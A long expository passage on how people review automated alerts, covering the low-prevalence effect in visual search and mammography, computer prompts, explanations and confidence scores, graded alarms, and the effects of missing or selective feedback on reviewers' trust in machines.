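Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks for intrusions, face a similar problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed these analysts for *99% False Positives* (2022). The analysts attributed most of their unhelpful alerts to what the paper calls benign triggers. These alerts correctly report unusual activity that turns out to have a legitimate reason, such as an administrator running a network scan. The study is qualitative, so the percentage in its title is not a measured false-alarm rate.

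In a benign trigger, the rule works as designed but nobody needs to act, as when a drug alert flags a combination that the doctor prescribed on purpose. Engineers can't fix this just by making detection more accurate, because the missing information is about what the organisation's own staff are doing. An analyst who learns that one type of alert always comes from the administrators' activity will reasonably start dismissing it on sight. An intruder who uses the administrators' tools may then set off the same alert and escape notice.

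That last step is an inference from how people treat repeated alerts in other settings. Interviews can't show how many real attacks analysts dismiss. To measure that, researchers would have to put simulated attacks in the ordinary queue and record what analysts did with them.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss rare problems when no machine is involved. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and up to 30% of the time when only 1% did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment and many later ones with similar results.

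Trained radiologists probably also miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this during routine breast screening at an urban hospital. They slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload over nine months, according to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the research team's article in Scientific American, suggests that rarity might account for about half of the missed cancers. But the two settings also differed in other ways, since radiologists in a test session know that someone is checking their answers. A 2003 study of chest images by Gur and colleagues, cited by Kunar and colleagues, found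 that changing the prevalence of abnormalities made very little difference.

How often each type of problem appears matters, as well as how often problems appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players searched X-rayed bags for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A fraud analyst may therefore catch most stolen cards, which she sees every day, and still miss a scheme that appears once a year.

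### A stricter threshold or a shorter search?

People could miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before they say yes, or because they stop searching sooner. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 signal detection comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's decision criterion (how much evidence they need to say yes) was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while d′ (how well they distinguish targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. The shift in criterion did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after each trial whether they had been right, which many workplaces can't do.

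A stricter measured criterion may reflect a shorter search. A reviewer who stops early will come across fewer targets and fewer harmless items that look like targets, so her hit rate and false-alarm rate will both fall. Because the criterion is calculated from those two rates, she will appear more cautious.

Eye tracking distinguishes the two explanations better, and the results support both. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which most misses occurred because people stopped searching before they looked at the target. In a 2016 experiment, people searching for rare targets stopped sooner and more often failed to recognise a target they had looked at.

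Yet slowing people down does not solve the problem. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in 2007, including forced delays and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, and they also increased false alarms.

Inattention may explain why delays don't help, since a person whose mind is wandering gains nothing from a few more seconds in front of the image. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This explanation would also fit the decline in monitoring during simple, monotonous tasks described in the previous section.

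Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. Kunar and colleagues let participants correct their previous answer if they realised they had done this. In a mammogram search where 2% of images contained a cancer, allowing corrections cut the miss rate from 18.5% to 10.2%. Pressing "absent" had become so routine that participants did it even when they had seen the cancer.

A stricter criterion can be the right response when real problems become rarer. The formula for the best threshold in the section on measurement implies that a person should demand 99 times as much evidence (as measured by β) when prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, if the harm from each type of error stays the same. The shift is harmful if a miss is bad enough to outweigh the rarity of real problems. If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless follow-up, the right threshold at 1% prevalence is the same as it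 would be at 50% prevalence if the two errors were equally bad.

### Computer prompts in a search for rare cancers

In the first section's queue, real problems make up 0.5% of all items, but 8.3% of flagged items and only 0.05% of unflagged ones. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be weaker for flagged items and stronger for unflagged ones, where only the reviewer can catch the problems the machine missed.

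Kunar and colleagues tested how people search for rare cancers with computer prompts. Each experiment had 24 volunteers, none of them radiologists. The researchers pasted an image of one particular cancer, which participants had learned to recognise, into real mammograms. In the low-prevalence condition, each participant viewed 5,000 images, 100 of which contained the cancer. A red box correctly marked 60 of these cancers, appeared in the wrong place for another 20, and was absent for the remaining 20.

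| | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (separate experiment) | 0.7% missed | 10.2% missed |
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% missed | 5.6% missed |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% missed | 14.8% missed |
| No box on this image | 1.7% missed | 25.8% missed |

When cancers were rare, a correct box roughly halved the miss rate, but the absence of a box more than doubled it. Weighted by how often each situation occurred, the overall miss rate was about 11.5% with the aid, slightly higher than the 10.2% in the experiment without it. If these rates held and the software drew no box at all when it missed a cancer, it would have to mark about 77% of cancers to match the miss rate without the aid. Kunar and colleagues cite estimates for real systems that range from 57% to 85%, depending on the cancer.

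The aided participants viewed five times as many images as the unaided group, which weakens the comparison because fatigue or boredom may have added to their misses.

This result is surprising after the alarm experiments. The software also put boxes on 1,170 images without a cancer, so only about 5% of its boxes were right. Much milder false-alarm problems reduced reliance on silence in the work of Dixon and colleagues and in the digit experiment, but here people relied on it heavily. A likely reason is that silence was nearly always right, since only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a cancer. The researchers had also told participants that a box would probably mark the cancer if there was one. In the two alarm experiments, half the trials contained a target, so people had more reason to keep looking. Nobody has shown that this difference explains the conflicting results, but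 it is a reason to be cautious about applying findings from balanced laboratory tasks to queues where real problems are rare.

False boxes caused few additional errors in this experiment. At low prevalence, participants reported a cancer in 2.8% of the cancer-free images with a box and 2.0% of those without one. They knew exactly what they were looking for, so they could quickly dismiss a wrong box.

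That changed in a later experiment with a more ambiguous target. Participants looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, and cancers again appeared in 2% of images. They reported a mass in 47% of the mass-free images that had a box and 32% of those that had none, compared with 13% of mass-free images in the matching experiment without an aid. But they missed only about 10% of cancers overall, compared with 20% without the aid. The boxes seem to have made people more willing to report a mass, even in images without a box. The low-prevalence effect also disappeared, mainly because people missed more than expected when masses were common.

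The same kind of prompt, with more wrong boxes than right ones, led to very few commission errors in one task and a great many in another. The tasks differed in how easily a person could see that a box was wrong. The number of false alerts can't explain the difference in errors.

### Whether a busy reviewer confirms or dismisses

A reviewer without enough time to check every alert needs a default answer. When most alerts are false, that favours dismissing them, since dismissal will usually be right. Reviewers have more reason to accept an alert when the item is ambiguous, as in Kunar's experiment with eight masses. Screen design and workplace rules probably matter as much as precision or ambiguity.

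In the annotation experiment from the first section, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A modest inference is that alert reviewers will also drift towards whichever button ends the task sooner. They may agree by habit as well as dismiss by habit. Among the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed, one described cancelling alerts mindlessly by type, and another described "going Yes, yes, yes, through all the tick boxes".

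Time limits alone can determine whether reviewers confirm or dismiss by default. The two reviewers in the first section have 80 hours for 5,425 alerts. Suppose that dismissing an alert takes ten seconds and confirming one takes five minutes, because the reviewer must open an investigation and fill in a form. Even without checking any alerts, they can confirm at most 806, or 15%, and must dismiss the rest. If the bank instead requires a five-minute written justification for each dismissal and lets reviewers confirm with a click, they can dismiss at most 806 and must confirm at least 4,169 false alarms, even if they recognise every one.

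Blame probably has a similar effect. Students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues even when both were equally reliable, which the researchers attribute to a fear of missing something. But the experiment measured checking, and the students faced no blame, so it is a further inference that an analyst who would lose her job over a missed intrusion will escalate doubtful alerts, while a bank employee who hears only from customers with blocked cards will let doubtful payments through. In Allegheny County, call screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with the mandatory label but not to investigate it. This rule made closing a case slower and also made it easier to blame screeners for doing so, so the county's records can't show how much each affected their decisions.

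## Do explanations and confidence scores help reviewers?

An explanation helps reviewers when it makes the machine's answer much easier to check. Most explanations don't do this, and people who see them often accept more of the machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Confidence scores have a better record, but they help only if they match how often the machine is right and the reviewer would act differently on high and low scores.

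An explanation is whatever the machine adds to show why it gave an answer, such as highlighted words, a heat map over an X-ray or a written argument. Designers hope it will expose bad reasoning. If software flags a scan for lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the alert. But an explanation can just make an answer more persuasive. A fraud analyst who reads that a customer's card was used abroad at 3 a.m. may find the alert convincing, even though the customer may be travelling.

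Experiments can test whether explanations expose bad reasoning or make advice more persuasive. In the first case, people should accept less wrong advice and about as much correct advice as before. In the second, they should accept more of both.

### Persuasion, whether the advice is right or wrong

In early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even an explanation they hadn't understood.

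Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. They recruited 1,626 people online. Each person judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

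On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve people's scores in any of the three tasks compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence score, even when a person rather than software had chosen the highlighted text. On the beer reviews and the test questions, people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts.

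The book reviews were an exception, since people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely on the AI less.

The confidence score was hard to improve on because it was already a good guide to when the AI was right. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted the AI's 25 most confident answers and judged the rest herself with 82% accuracy would average 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. The beer-review participants also scored 89%, though they may have reached it in another way.

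The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because a person who doubts a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% rated the AI useful when it came with the human-chosen version of these explanations, compared with 57% when it came with only a confidence score.

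*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and also found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users but were often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps on mammograms improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. Changing the amount of detail does not reliably solve the problem. Very simple explanations misled psychiatrists the most in one study, while complex ones overloaded people choosing job candidates in another.

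The review is narrower than its size suggests. One study comparing people with different levels of knowledge about AI accounted for 9,000 of the participants. Romeo and Conti included only experiments published in English in peer-reviewed journals between January 2015 and April 2025. They excluded preprints and conference papers, so the experiment by Bansal and colleagues is not among the 35. They acknowledge that their search missed relevant studies. They also searched only for studies that mentioned automation bias, overreliance or cognitive bias, which may have favoured studies that found a problem.

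### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

One study in the review, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), did find that explanations could reduce overreliance. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted the path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

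In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort. Solving a small maze is about as easy as tracing the AI's path through it, so the path doesn't make checking easier. In a large maze, tracing the path is much faster than solving the maze, so people have more reason to check the AI's answer.

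Further experiments supported this account. When the researchers wrote the path as directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it, people followed wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation, although the directions contained the same information. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

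The mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong suggestion came with a visibly broken path, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. The experiments show how people use explanations that always reveal errors when checked, but many real explanations can be checked without revealing an error.

### Can the reviewer verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general account of why the maze paths helped and the highlighted reviews didn't. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that its faithfulness to the machine's reasoning matters much less. They compare the useful cases to puzzles such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, where finding a solution can take very long but anyone can check one quickly.

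To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the tasks, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement.

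Their account fits the beer reviews well. A review can open with praise and end in disappointment, so highlighting the praise doesn't show whether the review is positive overall. The account fits the law school questions less clearly. A reader can check a written argument in principle, but doing so may take as much thought as answering the question.

The maze results show that an explanation can fail to help even when people can verify the answer. People could check every path, yet the highlighting helped only in large mazes and the written directions did not help at all. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree and stressing the effort it takes. The rule that best fits both sets of experiments is that an explanation reduces overreliance when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task without it, though the improvement on the book reviews is an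 exception.

By this rule, some explanations should help reviewers much more than others. If a drug alert shows the prescribed dose, the patient's weight and the maximum dose for that weight, a pharmacist can check the alert in seconds. The fraud analyst can confirm that the purchase took place abroad at 3 a.m. and still not know whether the customer made it. A cited source helps if the passage answers the question, as when a trustworthy biography states where someone was born, but not if it only covers the same topic. Reviewers cannot verify some alerts, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, at the time they have to decide.

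Checking an explanation can show that the AI's reasoning is wrong without showing that its answer is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit it suggested could still be right. A reviewer who finds a bad reason must therefore judge the case from scratch, or she may dismiss a correct alert. Explanations of alerts also don't help reviewers find problems that the machine failed to flag.

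### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how such arguments affect people diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. In the first, 623 lay people each looked at 12 images and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave the correct answer for ten of the 12.

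Participants saw the classifier's answer and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images. GPT-4V was explaining the classifier's answer, not its own, so its text supported that answer even when it was wrong.

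The table shows how much each kind of help changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. They did better overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with showing only the answer and confidence, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so the advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. In a queue where only 8.3% of alerts are correct, explanations this persuasive would probably do harm, although people would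 learn to distrust advice that was nearly always wrong.

The written explanations seldom described features that were not in the image. More often, they cited real criteria for melanoma, such as asymmetry, that the image met only partly or unclearly. A lay person can't easily check such a claim. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone, so other models or instructions could have a weaker effect.

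In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for each image, and the images covered a much wider range of conditions. Wrong AI answers hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. However, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. The comparison with 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more on the same task, is better evidence that expertise helps. Written explanations also made the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI).

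Specialists may benefit more from explanations than lay people do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations resembling a dermatologist's own improved diagnosis. A related paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also made dermatologists more confident and more trusting of the system. Dermatologists can compare a feature named in an explanation with the image, so they may be able to verify an explanation that would merely persuade a lay person.

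### Seeing the explanation before judging

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some judged each image without the AI, then revised their answer after seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer first, then reconsidered the image with that answer hidden. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study's publication in Nature Medicine in August 2026, emphasises that even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first.

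The researchers called participants fully deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. Among doctors who saw written explanations, showing the AI's output first raised the fully deferential share by 19 percentage points. Among lay people, the average increase across all kinds of help was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment.

The figure for doctors is less reliable than it looks because the groups were small. The experiment divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points is about four people. The measure may also count doctors as deferential when they ignored the AI. A doctor who ignores it and is right 11.5% of the time will get both of two difficult images wrong about 78% of the time. This problem affects both orders, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it makes the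 difference harder to interpret. The order had no detectable effect on the final accuracy of either group.

Other experiments in Romeo and Conti's review provide stronger evidence that order matters. In one, people assessing a defendant's guilt agreed with wrong AI assessments more often if they saw them before forming their own view. In another, radiologists and cardiologists made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice first, but wrong advice also influenced them more. Asking reviewers for their own judgement first can therefore reduce the benefit of correct advice.

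### Graded alerts

A machine can also show how likely an alert is to be right without giving reasons. A *graded alert*, which alarm researchers call a likelihood alarm, has two or more levels, such as red for a probable problem and yellow for a possible one. It reduces a confidence score to a few levels, so a busy reviewer can read it at a glance.

In Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, people trusted graded alarms more than single-level ones and did better with them, both in responding to alarms and in a second task done at the same time. In Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, people responded to about 70% of single-level alarms, of which 43% were right. With the graded version, they responded to 99% of red alarms, of which 88% were right, and to 31% of yellow warnings, of which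 29% were right. They ignored more alerts in total with the graded version, but mostly ones likely to be false.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then ran a similar experiment with 44 students, who did arithmetic while deciding whether to repair containers in a simulated chemical plant. Every version of the alarm flagged 68 of 100 containers, and students had no other information to judge by. With a single alarm level, they responded to 38 of the 68 alarms. With two levels, they responded to all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 52 yellow warnings. The two-level alarm led to fewer needless repairs but did not significantly reduce missed problems.

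This result follows from the precision figures. About 29 of the 68 flagged containers were faulty, 14 of them at the red level and 15 at the yellow. If students chose at random within each level, those with a single level would have missed about 13 faulty containers and repaired 22 good ones, while those with two levels would have missed 11 or 12 and repaired about ten.

Students could have done better still. They lost two points for either kind of mistake, so the best policy was to repair a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. Under this policy, students with a single alarm level would have ignored every alarm and made 29 mistakes, while those with two levels would have responded to red alarms, ignored yellow ones and made 17.

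This improvement depends on *calibration*, which means that the stated probability for each level matches the share of alerts at that level that are right. The next table applies the same policy to two hypothetical alarms with misleading labels:

| Alarm | Faulty/good at red | Faulty/good at yellow | Best policy if the labels were true | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level, labelled 43% | n/a | n/a | Ignore all | 29 |
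| Calibrated: red 88%, yellow 29% | 14/2 | 15/37 | Repair red only | 17 |
| Yellow wrongly labelled 60% | 14/2 | 15/37 | Repair both | 39 |
| Same labels, but levels assigned at random | 7/9 | 22/30 | Repair red only | 31 |

In the third row, the machine sorts the containers as well as the calibrated alarm, but the wrong label leads people to repair everything. In the last row, the colours carry no information. Both versions are worse than having no levels, because people act on a false distinction.

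Calibrated confidence levels can also leave a reviewer's best decision unchanged. At the bank in the first section, a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a blocked genuine payment, so blocking is better whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 4.8%. If the bank's alerts came in two levels, with an 88% and a 29% chance of fraud, a reviewer who couldn't check a payment first should block it at either level. The levels would help only if the reviewer had time to check some alerts and needed to choose which.

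Adding more warning levels does not necessarily help. When the same experiment split the yellow warnings into amber (50% right) and yellow (18% right), students made fewer mistakes, but they responded to only one of the 34 yellow warnings. They may have treated yellow as no alarm, in which case a stricter single-level alarm might have worked as well. If an alarm flagged only the red and amber containers and people repaired all of them, they would make about 17 mistakes, the same as with the best policy for two levels.

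Students in these plant simulations usually could not inspect a container. Wiczorek and Manzey found that people did best when they had a graded alarm and could check the underlying data. However, when Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more costly in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, they found no advantage for graded alarms.

Graded alerts may even worsen reviewers' performance when the machine is very accurate. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students search baggage images for weapons using software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. At 90%, the software alone had a d′ of 2.56. Students scored about 11% higher than the software when it gave a plain "danger" or "safe" message, but only 1.87 when it added two intermediate levels for uncertain cases. The levels did convey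 useful information: 24 of 27 "danger" images contained a forbidden item, compared with three of seven "warning" images. Perhaps the signs of doubt encouraged students to overrule an accurate machine. However, each accuracy level had only six students, so the result needs repeating.

Calibration is also hard to maintain. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's confidence scores before showing them, because neural networks often produce probabilities that don't match their accuracy. A correction made on one set of items can fail on another. Suppose the share of faulty containers falls from 30% to 3% while the alarm works as before. The share of red alarms that are right would drop from 88% to about 34%, and only 3% of yellow ones would be right. The students in the plant simulation heard a sound after every wrong decision during practice and then learned the true precision of each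 level, but if nobody in a workplace checks the outcomes, the red label will still show 88%.

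## What happens when reviewers seldom learn whether they were right?

People who learn promptly whether a machine's advice was right come to rely less on a bad machine than on a good one. Without that feedback, they tend to keep relying on the machine as much as they did at the start, or to judge it by how often it agrees with them. Few alert reviewers get prompt and complete feedback, and the partial feedback they do get can mislead them.

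### Absent, delayed, noisy and selective feedback

Feedback is absent when a reviewer never finds out whether she was right. A security analyst who dismisses an alert about an unusual login may never learn whether someone had stolen the password.

Delayed feedback arrives after the reviewer has moved on to many other cases. A radiologist may hear about a missed cancer a year later, when she no longer remembers what she saw in the image. Even a delay within one experiment can hinder learning. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people learning to sort items into categories were right 82% of the time with immediate feedback and 74% with deferred feedback. The true difference was probably larger, because the researchers excluded participants who failed to learn the categories, 17 with deferred feedback and three with immediate feedback.

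When feedback is *noisy*, the outcome of a decision doesn't reliably show whether the decision was good. Suppose a combination of two drugs seriously harms 2% of the patients who take it. A doctor who wrongly overrides the warning for 50 patients has a 36% chance of seeing no serious harm, and may conclude that the warning is useless.

*Selective* feedback covers only some decisions, and the reviewer's own choices often determine which ones. One job can have all of these problems.

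Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied skilled professionals at work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that whether an expert's intuition deserves trust depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn its patterns. A predictable environment can still involve chance. A poker player can't know the next card but can learn which plays reliably improve the odds. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that learning such patterns requires immediate and accurate feedback.

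Many alert queues are predictable enough for a person to learn from. Overdoses, for instance, look much the same from week to week. But reviewers usually lack the opportunity to learn, so ten years in the job is weak evidence that someone judges alerts well. In fraud and network security, alerts may also be too unpredictable to learn from, because fraudsters and attackers change their methods to avoid detection.

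### What a reviewer's own record leaves out

The section on measurement described a reviewer who confirmed 120 of 1,000 alerts. Suppose every alert she confirms leads to an investigation, and nobody follows up the others. The table shows her results, along with the items the machine would screen but not flag in producing those alerts.

| | Real problems | Harmless items | Does she learn the outcome? |
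|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts she confirmed | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Alerts she dismissed | 23 | 857 | Rarely |
| Items the machine did not flag | 9 | 17,424 | Almost never |

Of her mistakes, she hears about only the 60 false alarms she confirmed. A blocked payment costs the bank $10 and a missed fraud costs it $200, so those false alarms cost $600. The 23 frauds she dismissed cost $4,600, and the nine that the machine missed cost $1,800. She might conclude from this feedback that she should confirm fewer alerts, although her threshold is already much too strict for these costs.

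A real bank would hear about some missed frauds from its customers, but perhaps weeks later and through another department. A missed network intrusion is less likely to be reported, because the intruder has a strong incentive to stay unnoticed.

In some jobs, reviewers who act on an alert can't learn whether it was right. A pharmacist who withholds a drug won't find out whether it would have harmed the patient, and a recruiter who rejects an applicant won't see how that person would have performed. These reviewers see only the mistakes they make by overriding alerts, when a drug does harm or a hire fails, so feedback pushes them towards confirming more alerts.

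In an early set of experiments, *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) found that people who had learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it. They had reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw. Three experiments in the follow-up, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, supported a more specific version of this idea, that when people don't learn the outcome of a case, they store it in memory with the outcome they consider most likely.

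Remembering dismissed alerts as false alarms can make a reviewer's estimate of how many alerts are real more accurate. If a reviewer dismissed 880 of 1,000 alerts and saw outcomes only for the other 120, half of which were real, she might think that half of all alerts were real. If she also remembered her 880 dismissals as false alarms, she would put the share at 6%, much closer to the true 8.3%. But she would also believe that she had caught every real problem among the alerts, when she had caught 72%.

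When reviewers fill in outcomes they never saw, their guesses are only as accurate as the beliefs they are based on. A security analyst who assumes that alerts about administrators' tools are harmless, and dismisses 200 of them unread, may later remember 200 harmless alerts, although she has no evidence about any of them. *Living and Learning*, a paper on recruitment decisions, similarly proposes that people update their beliefs based on the outcomes they have seen but can't correct for how their own decisions selected those outcomes.

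### Learning how good the machine is

A reviewer also needs to learn how far to trust the machine. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this depends on feedback. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, logic, probability and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025. On the first four, the researchers had the model argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, they had it argue against the student's original answer.

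In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, another 128 students had the same conversations but got no feedback. The model persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the three groups, so its record made no difference.

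Because the researchers had run these two experiments at different times, they repeated the comparison with 420 students, randomly assigning each to receive feedback or not. This time the fifth question was always one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint giving the model's answer, which is closer to an ordinary alert than a conversation is.

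| | Followed a model that had been right | Followed a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback made students much less willing to follow a model with a bad record, but it did not protect them when a model with a good record suddenly gave wrong advice. In the conversations, 67% of students with feedback followed that advice, compared with 38% of those without it. People learn from feedback how reliable a machine usually is, which doesn't help them recognise when it fails.

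Students' trust in the model began high and fell only when feedback exposed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected students to begin warily and come to trust a good model. In the second experiment, students without feedback thought the model that always erred was wrong more often than the one that never erred (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this suspicion didn't change how often they followed the model.

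The feedback in these experiments was immediate, correct and complete, which is better than almost any reviewer gets. The model's output was also meant to persuade, and the students had only four questions in which to notice a pattern. A reviewer who sees thousands of alerts might pick up clues that the students missed.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

When feedback is scarce, a reviewer's most obvious clue to the machine's accuracy is whether it agrees with her when she feels sure of the answer. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people do use this clue. Participants recruited online read profiles of people who had met at speed-dating events, predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

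The first experiment had 301 participants and 30 predictions. The first 20 concerned cases that people in a pilot study had felt confident about, though most of those people had been wrong about six of them. The model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right 70% of the time in all three groups. Nobody received feedback. People felt unsure about the last ten cases, for which all three groups saw identical predictions.

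On those last ten cases, participants whose model had agreed with them most were the most willing to switch to its answer, about half a standard deviation more than those whose model had agreed least. They also rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable, and followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

This result is more worrying because the model that participants trusted more could not have corrected the majority. It always agreed with them, so it repeated all six of their confident mistakes. The model that agreed least was equally accurate, but it got those six cases right and made its own six mistakes on cases that most people got right.

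Agreement is a sensible guide when the person is usually right and the machine's mistakes have nothing to do with hers. If a reviewer is right with probability p and a machine with probability q, and their errors are independent, then on yes-or-no cases they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a reviewer is right more than half the time, a more accurate machine will agree with her more often. For example, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate machine on 74% of cases, and with a 60% accurate machine on only 56%.

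A reviewer can't judge a machine's accuracy by how often it agrees with her if they make the same mistakes. Suppose she is 80% accurate, and so is a machine that makes exactly the mistakes she makes. It will always agree with her, so she will trust it more than a machine that is 90% accurate and errs independently of her. Yet the first machine can't improve any of her decisions, while the second is right in about 69% of the cases where they disagree (18 out of every 26).

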